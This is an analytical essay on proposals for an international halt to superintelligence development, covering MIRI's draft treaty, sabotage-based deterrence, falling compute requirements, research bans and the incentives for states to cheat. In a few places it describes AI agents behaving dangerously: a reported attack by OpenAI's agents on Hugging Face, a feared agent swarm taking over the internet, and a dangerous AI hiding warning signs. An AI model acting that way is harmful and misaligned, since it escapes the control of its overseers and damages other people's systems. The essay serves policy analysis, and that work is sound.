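The UN Security Council could impose a halt on countries outside the agreement. In 2004 it declared the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons a threat to peace and imposed duties on every country, regardless of which treaties it had signed. The Council could do the same for superintelligence and authorize force against violators, but any of its five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain) could veto the resolution. Article XII mentions an appeal to the Security Council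 as one of several things to try before using force, and would let members use force without the Council's approval.

Yudkowsky's precedent is Israel's June 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor near Baghdad. Israel said it acted in self-defense because Iraq meant to build a bomb. The Security Council, with the United States voting in favor, unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter and said Iraq was entitled to redress, but it did not impose sanctions on Israel. Osirak shows that a state can destroy a dangerous facility and escape serious punishment, but it counts against the claim that doing so is legal.

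Whether the strike worked is also in dispute. Yudkowsky argues that without it Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Some scholars of the Iraqi program think it made matters worse, because Saddam Hussein responded with a larger, secret effort to enrich uranium. Inspectors uncovered the extent of that effort only after Iraq lost the 1991 war. If these scholars are right, a strike on a data center could also backfire, because AI chips are much easier to hide than a reactor, and a government that had lost one data center to an airstrike would have reason to hide the next.

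Scher and colleagues cite more recent examples: the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors, Stuxnet, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. The Security Council did not expressly authorize any of these attacks. The examples show that governments do use force to stop weapons programs, with or without clear legal authority. But neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, and North Korea, which did, received only sanctions. The record therefore offers little evidence that a coalition would bomb a data center in a nuclear-armed country, the case discussed in the second TIME passage.

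### Sabotage without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states threaten one another's AI projects without first agreeing to stop their own. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplied training data to AI developers. They call the proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower dared to attack because the other could destroy it in return.

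Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from the fear that one state might use superintelligence to gain lasting dominance over all others, or might lose control of it. A rival would find either outcome intolerable, so it would try to stop the project before it succeeded. It might begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run without its operators noticing. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks and eventually bomb the data centers. Because each state knows that the others can do this, none should expect to win by racing ahead. To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and his coauthors want governments to make the steps of escalation clear in advance, build large data centers away from cities, and develop ways to inspect one another's projects.

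This arrangement requires much less of governments than the MIRI agreement does. They would not have to trust one another, set up an agency or give up their existing AI industries. They would continue to compete, and would attack only when a rival made a bid for dominance. The arrangement could also begin at once, because the great powers already have spies, hackers and missiles.

Critics, including researchers at RAND and MIRI, questioned whether the threat would deter anyone. Unlike a nuclear attack, a bid for dominance could be mistaken for an ordinary training run, or for a company using its AI to improve the next version, which AI companies now do routinely. A state that waited for clear evidence might act too late, and one that acted on weak evidence might start a needless war. Defenders can fairly answer that Cold War governments never knew exactly what would provoke the other side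 either, and that this uncertainty made them careful.

The comparison with mutual assured destruction is also weaker than the name suggests. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation, so each superpower hid missiles to make sure it could strike back after an attack. Sabotage has to succeed before the rival's project does, so it works only while data centers remain vulnerable. Each state therefore has a reason to bury its data centers, spread them out or improve their security, which makes the standoff less reliable. Even a successful attack might set the rival back only months, since it would still have its researchers, its methods and probably copies of its models.

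An agreement would remove some of these difficulties. Training above a fixed computation limit is easier to recognize than a bid for dominance, and inspectors could check a suspicious site before anyone attacked it. MIRI presents its draft partly as a way of avoiding war. It argues that states that come to understand the danger may attack each other's projects with or without a treaty, and that the agreement would give them other ways to protect themselves. This argument is reasonable for the two powers that would run the agreement, but a country that refused to join would still face the threat of missile strikes, now with the United States and China on the same side.

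## How long a halt could hold and how it would end

The MIRI agreement has no end date, and Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades. Its main limit is on the number of arithmetic operations used to build a model, but developers need fewer operations every year to build an equally capable one. Unless governments lower the limit, the halt will weaken even if nobody cheats.

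### How fast a fixed limit weakens

Scher and colleagues relied on a 2024 estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Anson Ho, that estimate's lead author, and colleagues found a faster rate. Epoch AI gives it as around six times less training computation each year for the same capability. Benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, become too easy within years or even months, so old and new models have often taken different ones. Ho and colleagues therefore put the models' abilities and the tests' difficulty on a single scale, then worked out how much of the improvement came from extra computation and how much from better software.

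If the requirement falls by a factor of $r$ each year, a model that needs $C_0$ today will need only $C$ after

$$t=\frac{\log(C_0/C)}{\log r}$$

years. At sixfold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁴, the most the agreement allows, in about 2.6 years. After 5.1 years it would take 10²², which anyone could use without telling the authorities. Sixteen H100s in a private office could do that in under three weeks.

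Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ operations. He wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, though he still called computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The next day, the forum user backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform* that the disclosure was really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring chips. Another user replied that Kaplan was describing most of the models, so the strongest could have used more.

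MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher rate, between 16-fold and 60-fold a year. It compares the models that reached each level of capability with the least computation up to that time, and it includes gains from post-training. A critic answered that the result depends heavily on a few models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, whose developers used a lot of computation to make up for inefficient methods, which makes later models look very efficient by comparison. Anthropic seems to train efficiently, so other developers would probably need longer than these rates suggest to match its models with a hundredth of the computation.

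### Whether the gains would continue

The calculation assumes that algorithms keep improving during a halt and that the improvements work in small training runs. Both assumptions are doubtful.

Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which require chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models algorithmic progress as driven by spending on computation. It measures capability by the length of the tasks an AI can complete, and concludes that capability grows in proportion to computation. If so, a halt that froze the supply of computation would also slow algorithmic progress. But the data come from 2019 to 2025, when capability and computation both grew steadily, so they cannot show what happens to capability when computation stops growing. The model also assumes that AIs could not keep improving AI software without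 more chips. Such improvement would be one of the main dangers during a halt.

Many improvements also help large runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, where a design called mixture of experts might save only a tenth of the computation in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but three quarters of it at 10²⁵. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, also seems to gain a larger advantage over the design it replaced as runs get larger, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

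Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the efficiency gains directly in small training runs. They took a published training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on different combinations of the two. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better text had made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. That rate is probably too low for larger runs, because the experiments used a hundred-thousandth of the computation the agreement allows and left out post-training.

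| Yearly fall in the computation needed | From 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP | From 10²⁶ to 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 7.2 years | 14.3 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 16-fold | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

Even at the slowest rate in the table, the computation needed falls too fast for a halt that has to last decades. If alignment research needs 30 years, as Yudkowsky loosely guessed in 2023, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would stay above the limit for that long only if the computation it needs fell by less than about 14% a year.

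### Lowering the limits

Governments could lower the thresholds as algorithms improve. To help them decide when, Article XIII lets the coalition's technical staff test models trained within the limits and see whether the same amount of computation now produces more capable ones. The staff can change thresholds, subject to the American and Chinese vetoes, between the Article XIV review conferences, which are held every three years and would be too slow for this.

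Lowering the training limit works only for a few years. The limit on unmonitored chips has to fall just as fast, or people could evade the training limit by using clusters that nobody inspects. If the limits fall threefold a year, the chip limit would drop from sixteen H100s to less than one within three years. If they fall sixfold a year, that would happen within two. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

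A limit on what a model achieves would not have to fall in this way. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on loss, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Loss measures how poorly a model predicts text after its first stage of training, regardless of how much computation that training took. Kaplan welcomes the idea but notes that loss does not depend on post-training. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do. Inspectors also could not measure the loss of a model they did not know about.

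### The ban on research

Lowering the limits cannot keep up for long, so the agreement also restricts the research that makes lowering them necessary. Scher and colleagues want to prevent sudden jumps as well as steady progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at once. Another jump like that could come with little warning. They also worry that someone might find a different approach to AI that needs hardly any computation, which would make tracking chips useless.

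Article VIII restricts four kinds of work:

- methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to train;
- ways of spreading training over many sites so as to avoid monitoring;
- better manufacturing methods for AI chips;
- faster or more efficient chip designs, because a data center that uses less electricity is easier to hide.

Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease or modeling the climate, would remain legal. An international office would decide which restricted work to allow under supervision and which to ban. Members could not fund, host, teach or publish banned research, so a company could not avoid the rules by splitting a project between countries. The wording would probably also have to cover ways of choosing better training text, since Patel and Han found that text contributed more than model design.

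Under Article IX, each government would set up an agency to explain the rules to researchers, punish violations and give people a secure way to report accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers in other countries, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues write that the penalties "may need to be severe" and suggest that governments consider extending the law on crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence.

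They admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". A scientist who thought of a faster way to train models could not publish it, teach it or perhaps discuss it with colleagues. The rules would also discourage research that is legal but close to the boundary, particularly if a mistake could lead to prison.

The boundary is hard to draw. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to draw it for a milder purpose, limiting how much computation AI companies use to make their models more capable. They concluded that no definition could match what really advances capabilities, and preferred to count some harmless work rather than miss dangerous work. Counting harmless work is reasonable when the penalty is a smaller computing budget, but much less so when it is a criminal conviction. They also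 thought they could ignore work that takes little computation. Article VIII has to cover such work, because ideas that take little computation to test are the hardest to stop.

### Whether governments can police ideas

Scher and colleagues offer the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as their main precedent. Under this law, information about making nuclear weapons is secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out without seeing any government documents. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Article VIII would treat banned AI research similarly.

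American courts have never settled whether the rule violates the right to free speech. In 1979 the government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine, to stop it from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. The case suggests that secrecy fails once enough people can work out the secret. But someone who knows roughly how a hydrogen bomb works still needs materials and factories to build one. A new training algorithm is more useful to a lone researcher, since it may run on chips the researcher can already use.

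Scher and colleagues also point out that the United States treated cryptography as a weapon under its export rules until 1996, by which time encryption software had spread around the world. Their most encouraging precedent is a voluntary one from 1975, when biologists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed not to carry out certain dangerous experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Many of those biologists shared the fear behind the rules, whereas many AI researchers do not share the fear behind a halt.

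A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten objected that much of AI progress consists of better algorithms, and that nobody can monitor every programmer who might improve one. Another reader answered that governments only have to stop the programmer from spreading the idea or running it on a large cluster, both of which are much harder to hide than writing the algorithm. This is a good answer if the idea helps only in large runs, but not if it also helps on sixteen chips.

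Scher and colleagues reply that few people do the work that matters most. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. The head of an Amazon laboratory said he would trust fewer than 150 people to build a leading model with a huge budget. Most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so ending funding and publication would stop many of them without surveillance. Governments could also pay them to do other work, as an international center founded in 1994 did with Soviet weapons scientists. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers might escape notice.

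These numbers are less reassuring if AIs can do the research. Inspectors can interview 5,000 people, but one person with access to a capable model might do work that used to take a team. The research ban would probably still slow progress a lot, because it would break up large teams and stop researchers from sharing results. But it seems less likely to keep the yearly fall in the computation needed below 14% for 30 years.

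### What the time is for

The halt is meant to provide the "stable period" in MIRI's 2017 plan without relying on an aligned AI, but people would have less help in using that time. In Arbital's example, uploaded researchers did a century of thinking in less than four days, whereas researchers during a halt would think at normal human speed.

Scher and colleagues want a halt mainly to allow time for alignment research, though they also expect leaders to need years to prepare for mass unemployment, human misuse of AI and the concentration of power. They think a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially but might also be too short. Since nobody knows how hard alignment is, they prefer rules that could last a long time but leaders could relax early.

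Some people think a short pause would be enough because AIs could do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues call this an irresponsible gamble, though they allow that it might work if developers were far more careful than today's. They argue that the first human-level AIs might not be able to solve the problem quickly, while stronger ones would be more likely to be dangerous themselves. They add that developers would have to know that these AIs were trying to help, or be able to get useful work out of them if they were not.

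Human researchers would have plenty to study, since nobody fully understands even the existing models, and the agreement lets the authorities permit larger training runs for safety evaluations. But researchers could not observe the problems that MIRI expects only in much more capable systems. They would need a theory that could predict those problems, and MIRI's research program failed to produce one.

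In *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest making researchers smarter by investing in ways to enhance adult human intelligence. They do not name a method there, and they add that people can support a halt without agreeing with this recommendation. The emphasis on adults makes sense because children born with greater abilities would need two decades or more to become researchers. Arbital's list of pivotal acts also included enhancing human intelligence.

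It might also shorten the halt in a way its supporters would not want. People clever enough to solve alignment could probably also find much better training algorithms, and some of them would break the research ban. Cederborg's worry about enhanced people whose values have changed would apply to them too.

### What would justify lifting it

Bourgon described the halt in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* as lasting until the state of human knowledge changes. Scher and colleagues are more specific, though they leave the details open. Before leaders lifted the restrictions, they might require:

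- a strong field of alignment research that has solved such problems successfully for years;
- an established consensus that the methods would work on a superintelligence;
- strong controls against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems;
- a globally monitored project that would develop AI with due caution.

The record of success would have to come from systems too weak to kill everyone. Yudkowsky argues, in his point about the first critical try, that such a record may be weak evidence about stronger systems, so a strict reader of *AGI Ruin* might never accept it. Experts who disagree about the danger today might not reach a consensus either. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes the ability to restrain AI development from the abilities to make it safe and to judge how risky it is. A treaty can provide the restraint, but governments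 would need to judge the risk well to know when to end it.

Both the United States and China would have to approve any relaxation of the main rules, so either could prolong the halt after the other was ready to relax it. The government that wanted to relax it could then withdraw under Article XV, but this would take a year, during which the other members would make sure it could no longer build dangerous AI. The 1987 missile treaty also had no end date, but the United States withdrew from it in 2019, accusing Russia of violations. That treaty had lasted 32 years, about as long as the proponents think a halt might need to last.

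A country that left a halt with its chips and data centers intact might need little time to start a large training run, so leaving would be more dangerous than leaving a missile treaty. Scher and colleagues considered closing the chip factories and destroying the chips, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They decided to keep both so that people could go on using existing models, and to let the United States and China limit yearly chip production. They also mention stronger safeguards that their draft leaves out, such as switches that would let each of the two countries permanently shut down the other's clusters, or chips that would stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licenses.

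A halt might also end because a government fears that a rival is close to building superintelligence, long before anyone has met the conditions for ending the halt. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders could one day have to choose between the risk that a secret project builds superintelligence despite the agreement and the risk of cancelling the agreement and building it themselves. Better algorithms would make such a secret project more likely every year.

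Other people fear that a halt would never end. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on a wave of investment that would be very hard to restart, and that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares say they want humanity to build smarter-than-human AI eventually, but they consider the present risk higher than moderate, so they would accept the danger of waiting too long. If wolajacy is right about investment, a long halt would also be more practical, because algorithms would improve slowly once the money was gone.

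### One project for the whole world

Some people would rather have governments build advanced AI together than stop everyone from building it. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage sketches a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva run jointly by many countries. He offers the idea to encourage discussion and does not fully defend it. Other proposals would put most of the world's most advanced computing power in a few secure facilities and ban large projects everywhere else.

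A single project would not have to race anyone, so it could take as long as it needed for safety, provided that the ban on other projects held. Ten projects that each carried an independent 5% risk of killing everyone would together carry a risk of about 40%, compared with 5% for one such project. Countries that received new medicines from the single project would have less reason to break the ban, and its researchers could study alignment problems that do not show up in small models.

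Some multinational proposals lack these advantages. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) recommends that "bridge powers" form a partnership so that they do not have to depend on the United States or China, but this partnership would add another developer to the race.

A project with no rivals could also become very powerful. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* considers a smaller version, a merger of the Western projects, and tentatively concludes that it would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though the paper calls this very uncertain. A worldwide project would answer to more governments, but nobody outside it could compete with it or easily resist it.

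In 2017 Yudkowsky had dismissed a good global project as impossible to bring about, and by 2025 the proponents had a further objection. In a September post, MIRI (2025) imagined that governments had already set up such a project under tight controls and banned all others, and wrote, "By far the likeliest outcome of this is that we all die." Yudkowsky and Soares compare the project's staff to alchemists, who would be no better at turning lead into gold if they all worked in the same laboratory. Removing a project's nine competitors hardly helps if that project alone carries a 90% risk, but this objection is only as strong as their belief that alignment is far beyond current science.

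Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that the people in charge would keep saying no. Over several decades, the director would face thousands of proposals from researchers promising a cure for cancer if they were allowed to build a slightly smarter AI. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the Chernobyl operators had failed to complete their safety test in three earlier attempts, and that NASA had delayed the space shuttle *Challenger* three times before its fatal launch. "Three delays seems to be the human limit," they write. They admit that they know less about institutions than about AI. Two disasters are poor evidence of such a limit, since space agencies have delayed many other launches more than three times without losing anyone.

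The same worry applies to a halt. Its officials would also have to refuse attractive requests for decades, including exceptions for medical models, and some would want to be remembered for a cure. Refusing would be easier for them, though, because they would not be running a laboratory meant to build what they were supposed to prevent.

Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored project among the possible conditions for ending the halt. Supporters of a CERN for AI want something close to that now. They can argue that if better algorithms will let a careless group build superintelligence in ten years, and alignment research needs thirty, it is better to start a careful project early than to hope that the halt lasts. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a careful project that does not know how to align a superintelligence would only kill everyone sooner.

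## Whether governments would agree to a halt

Two rival governments would have to start a halt that might last for decades. Each would have to give up a technology that it might expect to make it the most powerful state in history, and believe that the other was doing the same.

### When breaking a halt pays

Suppose the United States and China have both stopped, and one of them considers building a superintelligence in secret. If the project goes well, that government gains $G$ compared with staying in the halt. If it goes badly, everyone dies and the government loses $D$. Its leaders put the chance of extinction at $p$, so on average they expect to gain

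$$(1-p)G-pD$$

Cheating pays when this is above zero, which means that

$$p<\frac{G}{G+D}$$

If leaders value winning at 10 and extinction at -100, they expect to gain from cheating on a halt when they put the risk of extinction below about 9%. This threshold changes a great deal with the values they assign to the two outcomes.

| Value of winning ($G$) | Cost of extinction ($D$) | Cheating pays if $p$ is below |
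|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 50 | 100 | 33% |
| 100 | 100 | 50% |

A leader who cares about all future generations might set $D$ at a hundred times $G$ and keep to the halt even if the risk were only 1%. Someone who thinks a future without superintelligence would be almost as bad as extinction might set $D$ and $G$ nearly equal.

The formula uses leaders' estimates of the risk, which may differ from the actual risk. If Beijing's estimate is 50% and Washington's is 2%, Washington has a reason to cheat and Beijing has a reason to expect it to.

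Good inspections lower the level of risk at which leaders will comply with a halt. Suppose inspectors have an even chance of stopping a secret project before it finishes, and the government loses 5 if caught. With $G$ at 10 and $D$ at 100, the threshold falls from 9% to about 4.5%. Leaders who put the risk at 6% would then comply, but would cheat without inspections.

Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to stop if the other stops and to race if the other races. People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is too dangerous for that description. They are right about any government whose $p$ is above its threshold, since it has no reason to cheat on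 a rival that has really stopped. It might still race against a rival it suspects of cheating, because holding back would leave it exposed to the rival's superintelligence anyway.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, worked out when each kind of situation arises. In their model, two states choose to race or pause. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe that ruins both states. They chose 15% after looking at surveys of AI researchers. $C$ is the harm from the catastrophe, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1.

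If two evenly matched states know fairly well what it takes to win, and the winner gets everything, then according to the formulas in the paper's appendix, both race when $C$ is below about 1.6. When $C$ is above about 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. Between those values, they are in a trust dilemma.

If one state is far enough ahead to win 80% of the time when both make the same choice, it will keep to a mutual pause even if $C$ is only 0.04. The state behind will keep to it only if $C$ is above about 3.1, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. Under these assumptions, as long as the United States leads, it would have more reason than China to worry about the other side cheating.

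These thresholds are probably too low for the halt that MIRI wants. In the model, a state that pauses can still win because it keeps developing AI slowly and safely, but under the MIRI agreement nobody would have a superintelligence for decades. The simpler formula above fits that case better. By that formula, at a risk of 15%, leaders would agree to a halt only if they thought extinction at least 5.7 times as bad as winning is good.

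The model also treats each country as a single decision maker. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president faces an election every four years, and may prefer a policy that helps in the short term over one that is better for the country in the long term.

### MIRI's path to an agreement

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to stop. In an appendix to their draft, they describe a hypothetical scenario in which the two governments reach that point in stages, but they do not recommend it as a plan.

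1. The American and Chinese leaders jointly promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or election systems. Both countries start tracking chips and studying methods of verification.
2. Senior officials set up secure channels. Each year the two governments confidentially tell each other what their most important AI systems can do and where their data centers are. They also give notice of large training runs.
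3. They negotiate limits on training, chips and research, and test ways of checking them.
4. The agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers work on alignment while governments prepare for unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

The first two stages would be useful even if no halt followed. Governments would give up little by promising not to attack hospitals, and advance notice of training runs might prevent a panic. Moving from the second stage to the third is harder, because governments would have to make concessions rather than just exchange information. A hotline would not make a president more afraid of superintelligence. MIRI expects the change of mind to come from elsewhere, perhaps from an alarming near miss, a popular movement or a better understanding of the danger among policymakers. It argues that the political will for a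 policy often appears suddenly.

That does happen, but a step-by-step approach also takes time. The United States and the Soviet Union took nine years to negotiate START I. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling sixfold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would fall below the agreement's reporting limit in about five years. Governments would have to go through the stages much faster than they usually negotiate arms control.

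MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the halt to a wartime alliance. Churchill, a lifelong opponent of communism, sided with the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. The essay describes a plausible future in which either the United States or China is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the other has enough doubt to hesitate.

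The past alliances that MIRI lists show that rivals sometimes cooperate. But Churchill could see that Germany was dangerous because it had been bombing British cities for months, whereas the danger from superintelligence has to be forecast. MIRI admits that this threat is less clear and hopes it will become clearer in time. The alliances were also short. By MIRI's own dates, the longest lasted ten years and several lasted two.

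### Whether China or a smaller country would race on

James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, whom Roussel and colleagues quote, objected that a ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute noted that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had announced a plan to reach superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. This is a good objection to the United States stopping alone, but a weaker one to a joint halt, which would also stop Alibaba.

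In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) thinks the two countries could make a pact without trust if they agreed on warning signs and enforceable brakes. Such a pact would be easier to negotiate than a halt, because neither side would have to give up anything until a warning sign appeared. Proponents of a halt would object that a dangerous AI might hide the signs.

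Even if both countries stopped, a third might carry on. In a post on countries that stay outside the agreement, MIRI acknowledges several ways they could undermine it. AI researchers could move to these countries. Companies there would not have to pay for monitoring and could undercut companies in countries that join, and the undercut companies would then lobby their governments against joining. Members might also secretly do forbidden research in countries outside the agreement.

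MIRI proposes that members give countries that join access to their computing clusters, and that richer members help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Members would punish countries that stayed out by banning imports of their AI services and denying them chips. Researchers who moved abroad to do banned work would risk arrest.

Denying chips is the strongest of these measures, because no country outside a coalition of the United States, China and their allies could make the best chips. MIRI accepts that better algorithms might eventually make up for a lack of chips, but thinks this would take an isolated country many years. That estimate looks optimistic if the computation needed keeps falling sixfold a year.

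MIRI wants at least as many countries to comply with a halt as comply with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Three countries that never joined that treaty have nuclear weapons, as does North Korea, which left it. The world has survived those four failures, but it would not survive a single violation of the halt if one superintelligence built anywhere would kill everyone.

### What countries would give up

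A government that tracks chips, inspects computer code and monitors researchers could abuse those powers. Scher and colleagues accept this but think the present course is much worse. They argue that if a company built an aligned superintelligence, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology ever made. They suggest keeping the new government powers narrow, sharing them among several countries and making their use transparent.

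This comparison is awkward for people who think nobody can align a superintelligence soon, because if it killed everyone, its owners could not become dictators. The reply better suits readers who are hopeful about alignment and worried about who would be in charge. Even they might object that the agreement would let governments keep using existing AI to watch their own citizens.

The agreement also gives up many of AI's future benefits. Scher and colleagues add that the United States would lose its technological lead and that industry and financial markets would suffer. These losses have become easier to imagine since they wrote. In 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which Vitalik Buterin (2026) contrasts with the chatbots of 2024 in *Contra Scott on SURA*. Companies could still run the models they had when the halt began, but people hoping that a better model would find a cure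 would have to wait.

Katja Grace, who has led large surveys of AI researchers, thinks people worry far too much about a permanent halt. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026), she argues that regulating AI too heavily would do only a tiny amount of harm compared with regulating it too little. She compares people who fear that development would never restart to a burning man who won't let anyone put out the fire in case he can never get warm again. Her argument is a good reply to the fear of a permanent halt, but it is less comforting to someone who would die during a halt of thirty years.

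Countries without leading AI companies have a different objection. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, describes people who expect AI to matter as much as the industrial revolution but not to replace everything people do. They want everyone to share AI because they remember what happened to countries that had not industrialized when their opponents had. A halt run by Washington and Beijing would look to them like a way to keep the technology for those who already have it.

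### How much depends on the proponents' forecast

Many critics say a halt makes sense only to people who accept one school's forecast. Kraus thought Yudkowsky and Soares's book left its main questions unsettled, and the founders of Mechanize rejected most of the book's premises. Buterin wrote that anyone with more than medium confidence about where AI is going is "totally crazy".

Leaders do not need to think disaster is likely to prefer a halt, however. With $G$ at 10 and $D$ at 100, someone who put the risk at 20% would keep to the agreement while thinking that Yudkowsky was probably wrong. Scher and colleagues say that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough. In this example 10% is barely enough, and it would not be enough if winning were worth 50. They add that people who care more about unemployment or war than about misaligned AI might also support a halt.

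Someone who believes the risk is 10% has reason to support a stop while researchers find out more, but less reason to support other parts of the plan, such as a halt of several decades or bombing a nuclear-armed country. The case for those measures depends much more on how hard alignment is and on how likely a particular project is to kill everyone.

*How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (Soares, 2026), an essay for the news site Zeteo, says that belief in a risk of at least 10% has "gone mainstream" among AI researchers. Zeteo paired it with an essay by Paris Marx, a technology critic who doubts the warnings. If Soares is right about researchers, the governments that employ some of them and fund many others have still not acted as though they believe the risk is that high.

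### Public support for stopping

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The prohibition it calls for is close to what the proponents of a halt want. The statement does not specify how much training to allow, who would inspect data centers or what to do about a country that refuses, and it does not commit any government to act.

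In the institute's own polling, which Roussel and colleagues cite, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. A separate poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC found that the same share thought AI was moving too fast. These results don't show that 64% would accept a halt, because someone can want AI to move more slowly without wanting it to stop, and neither pollster asked people to weigh the downsides of stopping, such as lost medicines or military action abroad.

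Andrea Miotti, who drafted a treaty in 2023, has kept appealing directly to governments. In his September 2026 TIME article, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, he argued that they should prohibit superintelligence without waiting for "another warning shot". No government has adopted his draft treaty or MIRI's.

### The industry's call to slow down

On 12 September 2026 the heads of three leading AI companies publicly agreed that AI development was going too fast. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for an immediate slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI endorsed it. An Anthropic researcher had resigned that week, publicly warning that AI might destroy humanity. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Amodei also referred to an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company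 Hugging Face. He feared that a swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like that of employees, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei also listed agreements the United States might make with its rivals. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. He thought an agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AIs that develop improved versions of themselves would be hardest. He argued that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast progress would give up little strategic advantage and might make AI much safer.

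Slowing AI development is far from halting it. If superintelligence is two years away at the present pace, halving the pace would provide two extra years. To give alignment researchers the thirty years that Yudkowsky once guessed they might need, governments would have to cut the pace to a fifteenth. People who think the alignment problem is nearly solved see value in a small slowdown, but proponents of a halt think it would only slightly delay everyone's death.

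Anthropic's policy chief also asked the US government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China. This might preserve the American lead that Amodei wants to use for safety, but it would give Chinese leaders a reason to suspect that the United States was slowing down only after making sure it would win. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to concentrate power in Anthropic.

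### Governments in autumn 2026

World leaders discussed the subject at the United Nations later that month. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, reports that Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and Presidents Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland asked for stronger controls. Altman and Amodei told the Security Council that countries should cooperate on common standards for testing models and be more open about incidents.

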